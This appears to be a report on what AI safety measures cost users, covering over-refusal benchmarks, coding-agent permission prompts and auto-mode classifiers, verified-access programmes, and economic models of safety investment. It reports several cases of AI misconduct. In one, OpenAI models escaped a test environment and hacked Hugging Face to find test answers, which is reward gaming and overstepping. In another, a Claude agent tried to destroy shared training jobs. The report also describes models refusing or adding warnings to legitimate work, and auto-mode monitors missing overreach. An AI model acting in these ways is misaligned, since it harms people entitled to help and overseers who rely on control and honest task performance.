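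Okonkwo and colleagues used Anthropic's API, the interface other programs use to send requests to the model, and saw no sign of a fallback answer from Opus 4.8 in 1,945 refusals. They treated this as a conflict with Anthropic's documentation, but according to the help page, API customers must turn the fallback on themselves. A client firm that hasn't done so receives a refusal and has no answer to show its own customer.

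### When the user is under attack

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-weight models and datasets, ran into hosted models' safeguards while responding to a break-in in July 2026. An AI agent system had uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines. The agent system then stole credentials and moved through several internal computer clusters over a weekend.

The security team wanted language models to read the attack log, which had more than 17,000 events. This meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried leading models through commercial services, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. The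 analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen credentials left the company's systems.

Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that the attackers were its own models. Sherman (2026) recounts in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. The safeguards on the hosted models had therefore hindered the victim and done nothing to stop the attack.

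David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, concluded that American companies have no reason to restrict their models on tasks that Chinese models perform freely. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an incident (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Delangue's company is built around open models, so it benefits if people believe this.

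The company was more careful in its written disclosure, where it said that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to test a capable model they can run themselves before they need one. That seems the better conclusion, because a classifier that accepts pasted attack code from investigators will also accept it from attackers who want to improve it. Sacks has a stronger case when a freely available model already does the job well, as GLM-5.2 did here, than when only a closed model can do it.

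Hugging Face's advice still shifts a burden onto companies that use these services. They have to choose and test a second model and pay for hardware to run it, because the service they already pay for may refuse to help in an emergency. Hugging Face had the staff and equipment to switch models during the incident, but a small business or a hospital might not.

### How much models over-refuse

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, has nearly disappeared on older general tests. XSTest, for example, contains 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous. A model that refused to explain how to kill a frozen computer program would do badly on this kind of test. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran 7,664 prompts from ten public collections through six models in August 2026 and found that the classic over-refusal tests hardly distinguish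 between models any more.

The picture is very different for specialist work. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same protein-design tasks in three versions. The harmless version used an ordinary human protein, the borderline version used a protein from a serious pathogen, and the dual-use version used a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. The wording stayed nearly the same, so differences in refusals should come mostly from the choice of protein.

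| Model | Harmless version refused | Dual-use version refused | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 66.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 13.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.5 |

Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless prompts as Opus 4.6. Both models refused every dual-use prompt, so Opus 4.7's extra strictness had no benefit on these prompts. Kimi K2.6 hardly distinguished between harmless and dual-use prompts, and Grok 4.20 distinguished between them best.

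A low refusal rate can also mean that a model rarely refuses even harmful requests. The team wrote 15 more prompts that asked outright for something harmful. Grok 4.20 and the Claude models refused all of them every time, while Mistral Large 3 refused about 1 percent of the time.

The dual-use prompts are plausible research requests, so a high rate in that column means legitimate scientists are also blocked, and a large difference isn't entirely good. The authors work at a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence. They tested only protein design, so their numbers don't measure over-refusal in biology generally.

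Outside biology, developers can't assume that a model that refuses more harmless requests is safer. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) covers 72 models that gave instructions to a health-care robot. On average they refused 11.9 percent of harmless instructions, and 44 of them refused fewer than 10 percent. The models that refused more harmless instructions were not noticeably better at avoiding harmful ones.

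### Which professions bear the most

Biologists who design molecules seem to be affected most. In the RefusalBench tests, the four Claude models together refused 10 percent of harmless requests to predict a protein's structure but 84 percent of harmless requests to design an enzyme. Molecular design increasingly runs as a chain of automated steps, and one refusal can stop the whole chain.

Cyber defenders have a similar problem because they use the same vocabulary as attackers. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues analysed 2,390 prompts that students had written while defending live systems in a US competition. Three models from 2024 refused or gave only vague help on 12.2 percent of them. The rate was 34.3 percent for analysing malware and 43.8 percent for hardening systems, which means closing off ways in before an attack. Rates for current models may be quite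 different.

Campbell and colleagues found no refusals for log analysis, the task on which hosted models blocked Hugging Face's requests. The results may differ because the students' logs contained less attack code, or because developers have added cybersecurity classifiers since 2024. Either way, users can't reliably tell from a task's name whether a model will do it.

Telling a model that you are authorised can make it more likely to refuse. The models refused 21.8 percent of the prompts that mentioned authorisation, for example by saying that the writer was on the defending team, and 11.6 percent of the rest. When the researchers removed those statements from the refused prompts, the refusal rate for that group of tasks fell to 13.7 percent. Attackers often pretend to be authorised, so the models may have learned to treat the claim as a warning sign.

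A professional title can get a user a fuller medical answer. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) describes a case from the medical test IatroBench in which a model gave a psychiatrist detailed advice on safely reducing a dose, but told a patient with the same problem only to see a professional. The patient had no way of knowing that the model had the answer. A title doesn't always help, though. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a test with 610 mental-health conversations, Claude Opus 5 refused 10, mostly questions about psychiatric drugs and requests that clinicians appeared to have written. Fable 5 refused 3, all about conditions such as Alzheimer's disease, and the other 18 models refused none, so outright refusal is now rare for most people asking about mental health.

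Before the August update, Fable 5 often refused questions about rare diseases. It refused nearly all the cases of childhood metabolic disorders in RareBench, such as phenylketonuria, but answered more of those involving autoimmune diseases that begin in adulthood. Okonkwo and colleagues could not find a consistent rule, so doctors could not plan around the refusals. The model answered two cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue, and refused a third.

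Court staff encounter refusals because their source material is disturbing. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court uses small models on its own computers to draft translations and summaries of documents, including rulings about sexual violence. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested five similar open-weight models on passages from 100 such rulings. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused to write 14.7 percent of the summaries, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B refused none.

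Some models translated the text but added warnings or comments about its content. Google's Gemma 4 almost never refused, so it would score nearly perfectly on a count of refusals, but it made such additions to 26.5 percent of its translations. In a court document, staff may read these additions as an attempt to influence how they see the case.

### Which languages bear the most

Yoon and colleagues found that safety training generally worsened answers more in other languages than in English. Newer tests also show that language matters, but their results differ on which users are worse off. Wuhrmann and colleagues had models translate the same passages into four languages. Meta's Llama 3.3 refused 13.6 percent of translations into French, 5.4 percent into English and 1.9 percent into German. Gemma added warnings most often in English, to 41.2 percent of translations. The researchers suspect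 that developers apply safety training unevenly across languages, which would explain why the models do worst in different languages.

*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports on older models that researchers asked to rewrite hateful sentences politely. False refusals were much more common in Spanish and consistently rare in Chinese. The researchers think the Chinese rate was low because the models failed to notice the hateful content, so it may not be a good sign.

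Refusal rates differ little between languages on ordinary medical questions. In *HealMed* (2026), GPT-4o refused none of 400 questions in English, six (1.5 percent) in Swahili and eight (2 percent) in Zulu. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 percent of questions across nine languages.

Speakers of African languages may lose more from irrelevant answers than from refusals. In *TukaBench* (2026), a safety test for African languages, models often refused close to half of the harmless prompts, which were designed to resemble dangerous ones. The difference from English was clearer in how often models misunderstood the prompt and wrote something irrelevant or incoherent. Better-targeted safeguards would reduce these refusals, but speakers would still need a model that understands their language.

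## What users pay in limits on agents and on access

Safety measures can take up a user's time even when no classifier blocks a request. An AI agent, a model that carries out a task by running commands and editing files, may have to stop for the user's approval before each step. Some users can't use a developer's strongest model until they prove their identity and occupation.

### What permission prompts cost in minutes

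Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long required users to approve every command and file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this as a safe default but says it prevents users from starting a large task and walking away.

Take an invented task, such as moving a program to a new database, that produces n prompts. If the user needs w minutes to notice each prompt and t minutes to answer it, then

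$$\text{user's time} = n \times t, \qquad \text{delay to the task} = n \times (t + w)$$

A user who glances at each of 60 prompts for 10 seconds spends 10 minutes on them, and a user who reads each command for a minute spends an hour. If both are doing other work and take two minutes to notice each prompt, the task finishes 2 hours 10 minutes late for the first user and 3 hours late for the second. In both cases, the agent sits idle for two hours because the user hasn't yet noticed a prompt.

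### Why approving everything protects so little

Few people seem to spend the full hour. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 percent. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. It matters more whether they notice the rare dangerous command.

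Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replace one approval prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of these commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved, and missed 6 that testers had refused.

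The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a programmer at work. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic also published the result to justify changing its default. Still, the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is too large for these factors to explain fully.

Quick approval also gives users no more protection per hour than careful review, although it takes less time overall. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a user who takes 10 seconds per prompt spends about 2.8 hours answering prompts for each dangerous command that appears, and about 20 hours for each one caught, because the user misses most of them. A user who took a minute per prompt and caught 90 percent of the dangerous commands would spend about 18.5 hours per catch.

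People review decisions more carefully when they have fewer and larger ones to make. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but they show that users read the plans.

### How users switch the prompts off

Users can turn off Claude Code's permission prompts, but not Anthropic's bioweapons classifier. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with the prompts disabled. Many other users had set up standing approvals. Among command-line users, 5 percent allowed every shell command, and another 43 percent had rules that Anthropic considers equivalent in practice.

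These users avoid nearly all of the alignment tax, and they usually put only their own files at risk. But an agent with access to shared systems can do wider damage. In one session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed other training jobs on hundreds of chips. If a classifier hadn't stopped it, the colleagues running those jobs would have lost their work for one person's convenience.

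### Sandboxes and automatic approval

A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files and network addresses an agent can reach. Inside it, the agent can work without asking for permission, because a mistake can't spread far. *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 percent in the company's internal use. At that rate, the 60 prompts in the example would fall to about 10, and an hour of careful reading to about 10 minutes.

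Users spend some of the saved time configuring the closed environment for each new tool the agent needs, and tasks that need the network or the rest of the computer can't run inside it. Anthropic has put most of its engineering effort on agent safety into boundaries of this kind, and reports that many of its most surprising security failures also occurred at these boundaries.

Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. A fast first check wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of harmless actions in Anthropic's own traffic. A slower check of the flagged actions reduced this to 0.4 percent, or about one mistaken block in every four tasks of 60 actions. After a block, the agent usually finds another way to proceed without the user's help. It returns to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

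The slower check also lets more dangerous actions through. The full system missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, often because the system took a vague instruction as permission for something drastic. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably worse for anyone who reviews every action carefully, but it is a large improvement for people who had switched the permission prompts off.

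Business customers who adopted auto mode submitted about 25 percent more pull requests (sets of code changes offered for review). This difference doesn't reliably measure how much the prompts had slowed them down, because the most active teams may have been the quickest to adopt auto mode. The classifier uses some extra computing power, but from August 7, 2026, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users for it on most subscription plans. Users on those plans had first lost time to the prompts and then paid usage fees for the classifier, and Anthropic now covers that expense.

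### Project Glasswing

A developer can also limit who uses a model. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, giving up the sales. It instead offered the model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. Access was by invitation only, with no self-serve sign-up, according to Anthropic documentation quoted by WaveSpeed, an AI vendor.

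Partners could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own code. The model cost $25 per million input tokens, two and a half times Fable 5's launch price, although Anthropic set aside $100 million in credits to cover usage. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic chose organisations whose code many others rely on. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before starting.

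This choice of partners makes sense if the aim is to protect the most people with the fewest users. The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and anyone who runs the repaired software benefits, including small firms that never used the model. But a small firm's own code isn't checked this way. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need tools this strong. Even if the number were only 200,000, Glasswing would have reached about one in a thousand.

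### Verified access for security work

Anthropic and OpenAI now let security workers apply for weaker safeguards. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and soon added more tiers, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. Anthropic rebuilt its programme in October with three tiers, described in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). All three tiers include recent Mythos models, so people outside Glasswing can now apply to use them.

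| Tier | Who can apply | Work it unlocks | What applicants provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported vulnerabilities | Identity or business check, description of the work, stored data |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised test attacks, developing exploits | The same, plus proof of the team's work, background checks and company-controlled devices |
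| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | The same, plus a detailed review involving the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | For individuals, government ID, a paid plan and a hardware security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security assessments, specialised cyber models | Details of the organisation, its security skills and its planned use |

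Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide for applicants, lists a target wait of two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, though high demand has made the second wait longer. Specialized Access has no target. An intruder moved through Hugging Face's systems over a single weekend, so a company in that position would need to have applied before the attack to have access in time.

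Applicants also give up privacy. An individual applying to Anthropic needs a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic then stores members' data to look for misuse, and by default people can review the requests that its automated systems flag. During an incident, that data could include the affected company's customer records and details of its weaknesses. Some organisations are exempt from this storage, but an independent researcher is unlikely to be.

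OpenAI requires individual members to sign in with a physical security key, a small device that proves the user's identity and can't be copied. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that applicants go through the kind of identity check banks use. OpenAI warns that with this stricter login, someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

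Approval doesn't remove every refusal. Daybreak Blue, for example, reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but users need Daybreak Red to reduce them on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Individuals can't apply for Red, so they have to choose between the newest model and fewer refusals.

### Slower progress for biologists

Biologists have had to wait longer for access. In August 2026, Anthropic was offering scientists up to $50,000 in credits per project, but biologists and chemists still had to use its Opus-class models because Fable 5 blocked professional biology. That month, Anthropic enrolled the first participants in what became the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life-science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with less restrictive biology safeguards.

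Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and at first offered it by invitation to selected American organisations, as R&D World reported in September. A biologist at a university in Kenya or Brazil therefore could not apply, whatever their credentials. By November, the life-sciences and cybersecurity programmes were the only ways to get access to the newest Mythos model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

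OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, and OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls before it grants access. Scientists who have no institution, or whose institution buys only from a competitor, don't qualify.

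### Why identity checks allow fewer refusals

The case for these programmes is that verifying identity lets the developer treat the same request differently depending on who sends it, which a classifier alone can't do. A verified identity is also harder to fake than a claim of authorisation typed into a prompt.

In the earlier invented case comparing thresholds, about 2 percent of the requests flagged at the middle setting were dangerous. If dangerous requests are a hundred times rarer among verified members, only about one in 5,000 of their flagged requests is dangerous. A developer that considers a successful attack a thousand times as bad as a wrongly blocked request should block requests whose risk of being dangerous is above about one in 1,000. It should therefore block a flagged request from an unverified user but answer an identically worded one from a verified member.

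Without such a programme, the developer would have to refuse the member or help the stranger. Avoiding that choice is a strong argument for verified access. But the hundredfold reduction is only an assumption, and it fails if attackers can join the programme or take over a member's account. An account with weaker safeguards is more useful to an attacker, which explains why members have to use hardware keys and undergo background checks. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the checks reduce the risk of misuse in combination with other safeguards, but doesn't promise that they will stop all of it.

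### Who is left out

Small security firms can join Anthropic's programme, but the Red Team tier favours established ones. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. If it has neither, Anthropic asks for a business registration at least a year old, two testers with offensive-security certificates, public information about the firm's services and evidence of recent client work. A new firm with one talented tester may therefore have to use a weaker model than a large competitor uses for the same job.

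Most small businesses don't have a security team and buy security services from someone else. Anthropic lets approved firms use the unlocked models for clients if each service is approved separately and the firm's own staff operate the model. OpenAI doesn't let members use Daybreak for customers and directs them to a partner programme. A dentist's office can therefore benefit only if its security supplier qualifies through one of these routes.

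Independent researchers can apply to both companies for the defensive tiers, but they have little recourse if they are refused. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a security researcher describes passing the identity check and still being turned down, although Anthropic had accepted the same person at once. OpenAI's support staff replied that they could do nothing. One complaint can't show how common this is, but OpenAI confirms that its support staff can't override a decision. After a technical error in its verification process, OpenAI also removed some members' access and asked them to apply again. It has apologised for the error.

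Access also depends on where people live. Daybreak covers only some regions, and OpenAI can't approve anyone outside them. After the June suspension, access to Mythos 5 came back first for a group of American organisations, while Glasswing partners abroad waited. If Anthropic had been able to check every user's nationality, it could perhaps have kept serving Americans throughout the suspension. But better identity checks also make it easier to exclude people by nationality.

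Excluding people does the least harm when it closely follows the risk. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends matching restrictions to each tool's level of risk and keeping access fair. By that standard, it is easy to defend requiring a security key before someone can use a model to write exploits, but much harder to defend refusing a qualified biologist because their university is in an excluded country or has no contract with the developer.

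## How the cost is divided among developers, client firms and users

Whoever pays for a safety measure directly is not necessarily the one who bears its cost. Most Claude Code subscribers, for example, stopped paying separately for the classifier behind auto mode in August 2026, but they may still be paying for it if Anthropic sets subscription prices a little higher than it otherwise would.

Economists call this division tax incidence, which *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) defines as who bears a tax once prices, wages and contracts have adjusted, regardless of who is legally required to pay it. The paper discusses actual taxes on AI and gives the example of a levy on AI companies that consumers, business customers or smaller firms end up bearing. The same reasoning applies to the alignment tax, because a cost affects a developer's prices in the same way whether a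 government imposed it or the developer chose it.

### How prices split a cost

In a competitive market, the split depends on how strongly each side reacts to price. The demand elasticity, E_d, is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent. The supply elasticity, E_s, is the percentage by which sellers increase what they offer. For a small cost added to every unit sold,

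$$\text{buyers' share} = \frac{E_s}{E_s + |E_d|}$$

To see why, suppose buyers pay a share x of the cost and sellers absorb the remaining 1 − x. Buyers cut their purchases in proportion to |E_d| × x, and sellers cut what they offer in proportion to E_s × (1 − x). The market settles where the two cuts are equal, and solving for x gives the formula.

With a supply elasticity of 1, buyers bear 50 percent of a safeguard's cost if the demand elasticity is also 1, and 10 percent if it is 9. If the safeguard adds $1 to the cost of a million tokens, the price rises by 50 cents in the first case and by 10 cents in the second.

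Demand is elastic when buyers have a close substitute. A programmer who can get equally good code from another service will leave over a small price rise, even if programmers as a group would pay almost anything to keep using AI. Developers can therefore pass on the cost of a safeguard much more easily when all of them have to run it than when only one adopts it. If a rival sells a similar model without the safeguard, the careful developer bears most of the cost.

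The formula covers costs that grow with use, such as the computing power needed to run a classifier. Fixed costs, such as a safety team's salaries, don't change which price is most profitable, so the developer's owners bear them unless these costs drive some sellers out of the market.

### Few sellers and costs without an invoice

The market for the most capable models is not competitive in this textbook sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. A company with few rivals can choose its price, and how much of a cost it passes on depends on details the formula leaves out. For example, a single seller facing a straight-line demand curve and a constant cost per unit passes on exactly half of any increase in that cost.

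More competition does not always increase the pass-through either. *Does competition increase pass-through?* (Ritz, 2023) shows that stronger competition reduces the pass-through if each extra unit costs even modestly more to make than the last. The usual intuition that competition ties prices more closely to costs relies on every extra unit costing the same. Both cases seem possible in AI, since a developer with idle chips can serve another request cheaply and one that is short of chips can't.

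Powerful sellers do not necessarily absorb costs. *Pass-through in a concentrated industry* (Miller, Osborne and Sheu, 2017) used 30 years of data on cement and found that producers passed on more than 100% of changes in fuel costs. This result may not apply to AI, because cement makers all buy fuel, while developers differ in how much they spend on safety.

There is little direct evidence about AI prices. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, found that a 10 percent lower price was associated with only about 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. If this reflected a demand elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07, and the supply elasticity were 1, buyers would bear about 94 percent of an added cost. But the study compared different models, and expensive models are often better, so the result is weak evidence of how many customers would leave if the same model became more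 expensive. The study does suggest that firms with critical work tolerate high prices while cost-sensitive users move to open models. If so, the firms that most need a particular model would bear more of its safety costs.

The cost of a refusal is harder to trace because it doesn't appear on any bill. Oxera's *If you don't know, you can pass* (2019) points out that a firm can raise its "effective prices" by reducing quality while charging the same. Suppose a user pays $20 a month and a classifier wrongly blocks one in 20 of the questions they need answered. Each useful answer then costs them about 5 percent more.

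A mistaken refusal gives the developer almost nothing, unlike a price rise, which moves money from the customer to the developer. The developer also can't spread the loss evenly over its customers, as it could with a small price increase, so whoever asked the question bears it.

### Tsoy's model of a developer and its client firms

A client firm stands between the developer and the final user, and can itself spend money on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells access to several competing client firms. In Tsoy's example, travel agencies use a chatbot to deal with customers, and an agency's reputation would suffer if the chatbot gave a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

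Each company maximises its profit, and they act in this order:

1. The developer decides how much to invest in safety training.
2. Each client firm bargains with the developer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each client firm decides how much safety training to add for its own product.
4. The client firms compete for customers.

The developer earns the fees and pays for running the model and for its own safety training. The client firms pay for everything else, including accidents. Tsoy assumes this in the main version because a developer doesn't fully control how its clients adapt and use the model.

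A client firm's cost per unit sold is

$$c = a + \frac{b}{(k + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

Here n is the number of training examples the developer collects and k is the number the client firm adds. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because general examples help less with a travel agency's problems than the agency's own examples do. The cost that remains even with perfect training is a, the amount poor training adds to it is b, and β is how quickly more training reduces that added cost.

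The model covers what Leike called development taxes. It has no performance tax, because Tsoy assumes that the companies have already chosen a balance between safety and usefulness and that more data only helps them reach it. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training.

### Why the developer may invest too little

In this model, every client firm has a target for total safety training, k_m, and adds whatever the developer has left undone:

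$$k^* = \max(0,\; k_m - n^{\rho})$$

Suppose ten client firms each have a target of 100, and ρ is 0.5. An example costs the developer $1 to generate, but costs a client firm $20 because an expert has to write it. If the developer collects 2,500 examples, they are worth 50 to each firm, and each firm adds 50 of its own. If the developer collects 10,000, they are worth 100 to each firm, and the firms add none.

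| Developer's examples | Developer's spending | Examples each firm adds | All ten firms' spending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | $2,500 | 50 | $10,000 | $12,500 |
| 10,000 | $10,000 | 0 | $0 | $10,000 |

The products are equally safe either way. If the developer did all the work, it would spend another $7,500 and its clients would save $10,000, so the companies together would save $2,500. But if the developer and the firms have equal bargaining power and agree on a flat fee, the developer earns only another $5,000 in fees, half of what its clients would save. This is less than the extra work would cost, so the developer stops at 2,500 examples.

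The problem arises because the developer spends its money on training before it bargains with the client firms, and by then it can't threaten to take the training back. The client firms would have paid for more training, but nobody agreed on a price beforehand. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem and suggests that a government subsidy to the developer could help, partly financed by taxing the companies that benefit.

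In the example, the developer's underinvestment makes safety more expensive without making the products less safe, because the client firms fill the gap. But if the developer's training is good enough that the firms add nothing, the developer alone decides how safe the products are, and it may stop too early if it recovers only part of the benefit.

A per-token fee raises the client firm's cost for every sale, so the firm sells less, while a flat subscription doesn't affect how much it sells. Tsoy finds that the developer earns more and invests more in safety when it charges a subscription.

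### Why competing client firms invest more than suits the industry

A client firm has an extra reason to reduce accidents because doing so can win customers from its rivals. Those customers are a gain for the firm but not for the industry, since another firm loses them.

Tsoy measures how similar the firms' products are on a scale from 0 to 1. With ten firms and a similarity of 0.5, the equations imply that a firm that lowers its own costs gains four times as much as the industry as a whole. If β is 1, each firm aims for twice as much safety training as would maximise the industry's combined profit.

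Customers also benefit from lower costs. When Tsoy adds their gains to the companies' profits, the firms in this example spend only about 3 percent more than the best level. That comparison leaves out any harm that accidents do to customers, so it is weak evidence that the firms spend too much.

Competition also has the opposite effect. When there are more client firms, each makes less profit and so has less to gain from safety training, but the developer can sell the results of the same training to more clients.

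The same equations show how much of a cost reaches the final users. If the developer raises the fee per unit of use by $1 for all ten firms, they raise their own prices by about 85 cents when product similarity is 0.5 and about 90 cents when it is 0.9. If only one firm faces the increase, it can raise its price by about 38 cents at a similarity of 0.5 and only about 17 cents at 0.9, so whether all firms face the increase matters more when their products are more alike.

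A rival developer or a free open-weight model lowers the fees client firms pay by giving them a better alternative. Tsoy finds that this doesn't reduce safety investment as long as the firms stay with the original developer, because the alternative lowers the fee by the same amount whether or not the developer does a little more training. The result requires some obstacle to switching, such as the expense of rebuilding a product around another model. Without one, developers would compete on price until none of them earned anything from their clients. Tsoy's client firms also pay for accidents themselves, so they want a safe model. A firm that doesn't pay for accidents might switch because the alternative has fewer safeguards.

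### How a weak rule can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a weak safety rule imposed only on client firms, and not on the developer, can make products less safe than no rule at all. A government might choose such a rule because client firms know what their products are for.

In the simplest version of their model, there is one developer and one client firm. The government announces any minimum standards, and the two companies agree how to share the revenue. The developer then brings the model to some level of safety, and the client firm can raise it further. Safer products earn more revenue, but each further improvement costs more than the last. With all the model's cost and revenue settings at 1 and the developer's share of revenue written as δ, the payoffs are

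$$U_{\text{developer}} = \delta\beta_1 - \beta_0^2, \qquad U_{\text{client}} = (1-\delta)\beta_1 - (\beta_1 - \beta_0)^2$$

where β₀ is the safety level the developer reaches and β₁ is the final level.

If the developer and the client firm split the revenue equally and face no rule, the developer raises the product's safety to 0.25 and the client firm adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.5. The developer has a reason to invest because the client firm would add only 0.25 whatever the developer did. Without the developer's contribution, the product would be half as safe and earn half as much.

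If the government requires the client firm to reach a safety level of 0.49, the developer can skip safety work entirely, because it knows the client firm will have to do all of it to comply with the law. The developer saves its entire safety budget and loses only a little revenue.

| Minimum standard | Developer reaches | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Client firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
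| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the client firm, equal revenue shares | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.49 for the client firm, renegotiated shares | 0.245 | 0.49 | 0.370 | 0 |
| 1 for the client firm, equal revenue shares | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the client firm | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The loss of safety in this example is only 2 percent. With equal revenue shares, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires, and one just above 0.375 reduces safety by almost a quarter. The developer ignores standards below 0.375. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this type where both companies get part of the revenue, some weak standard for the client firm backfires.

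The effect on who pays is much larger. Under the 0.49 rule with equal shares, the client firm loses nearly all its profit and the developer gains. When the companies renegotiate their shares after learning of the rule, as in Laufer and colleagues' example, the developer takes about 88 percent of the revenue and does half of the safety work, leaving the client firm with no profit.

A strict standard for the client firm alone can work, as the row with a standard of 1 shows. But the developer then does just enough to keep the client firm from giving up, again leaving that firm with no profit. Adding a standard for the developer achieves the same level of safety and divides the cost evenly.

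Both companies are better off under the two-sided standards than with no rule, but promising each other to follow those standards would not be enough. If the developer kept its promise and went to 0.5, the client firm would earn most by adding 0.25 and stopping at 0.75. The client firm's payoff would then be about 0.31 instead of 0.25, and the developer's would fall to 0.125, less than if it had promised nothing. The developer can foresee this, so the agreement would fail. Laufer and colleagues describe regulation as a commitment device that makes such promises credible, and think this may explain why some companies ask for regulation.

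### Why Tsoy's model does not backfire

In Tsoy's model, a weak rule for client firms changes nothing, and a strict one increases safety. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' results to the fact that they simplify costs and don't directly model competition and bargaining, although they do include a bargain over revenue. The formulas suggest a more specific cause, how a client firm responds when the developer does less.

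Tsoy's client firms have a target. In the example where the target is 100, they would reach it themselves if the developer cut back its training, so a rule that requires 80 never forces them to do more and gives the developer no new opportunity to leave work to them. Laufer and colleagues' client firm instead adds a fixed amount to whatever it receives. A rule makes it fill the gap left by a careless developer, whose product it would otherwise leave unsafe.

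How the cost is split also depends on when the companies bargain. In Tsoy's model, they agree on fees after the developer has invested, so a developer that leaves more work to its clients can't charge them as much. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the revenue shares are already fixed by then, so the developer doesn't have to compensate the client firm for extra work.

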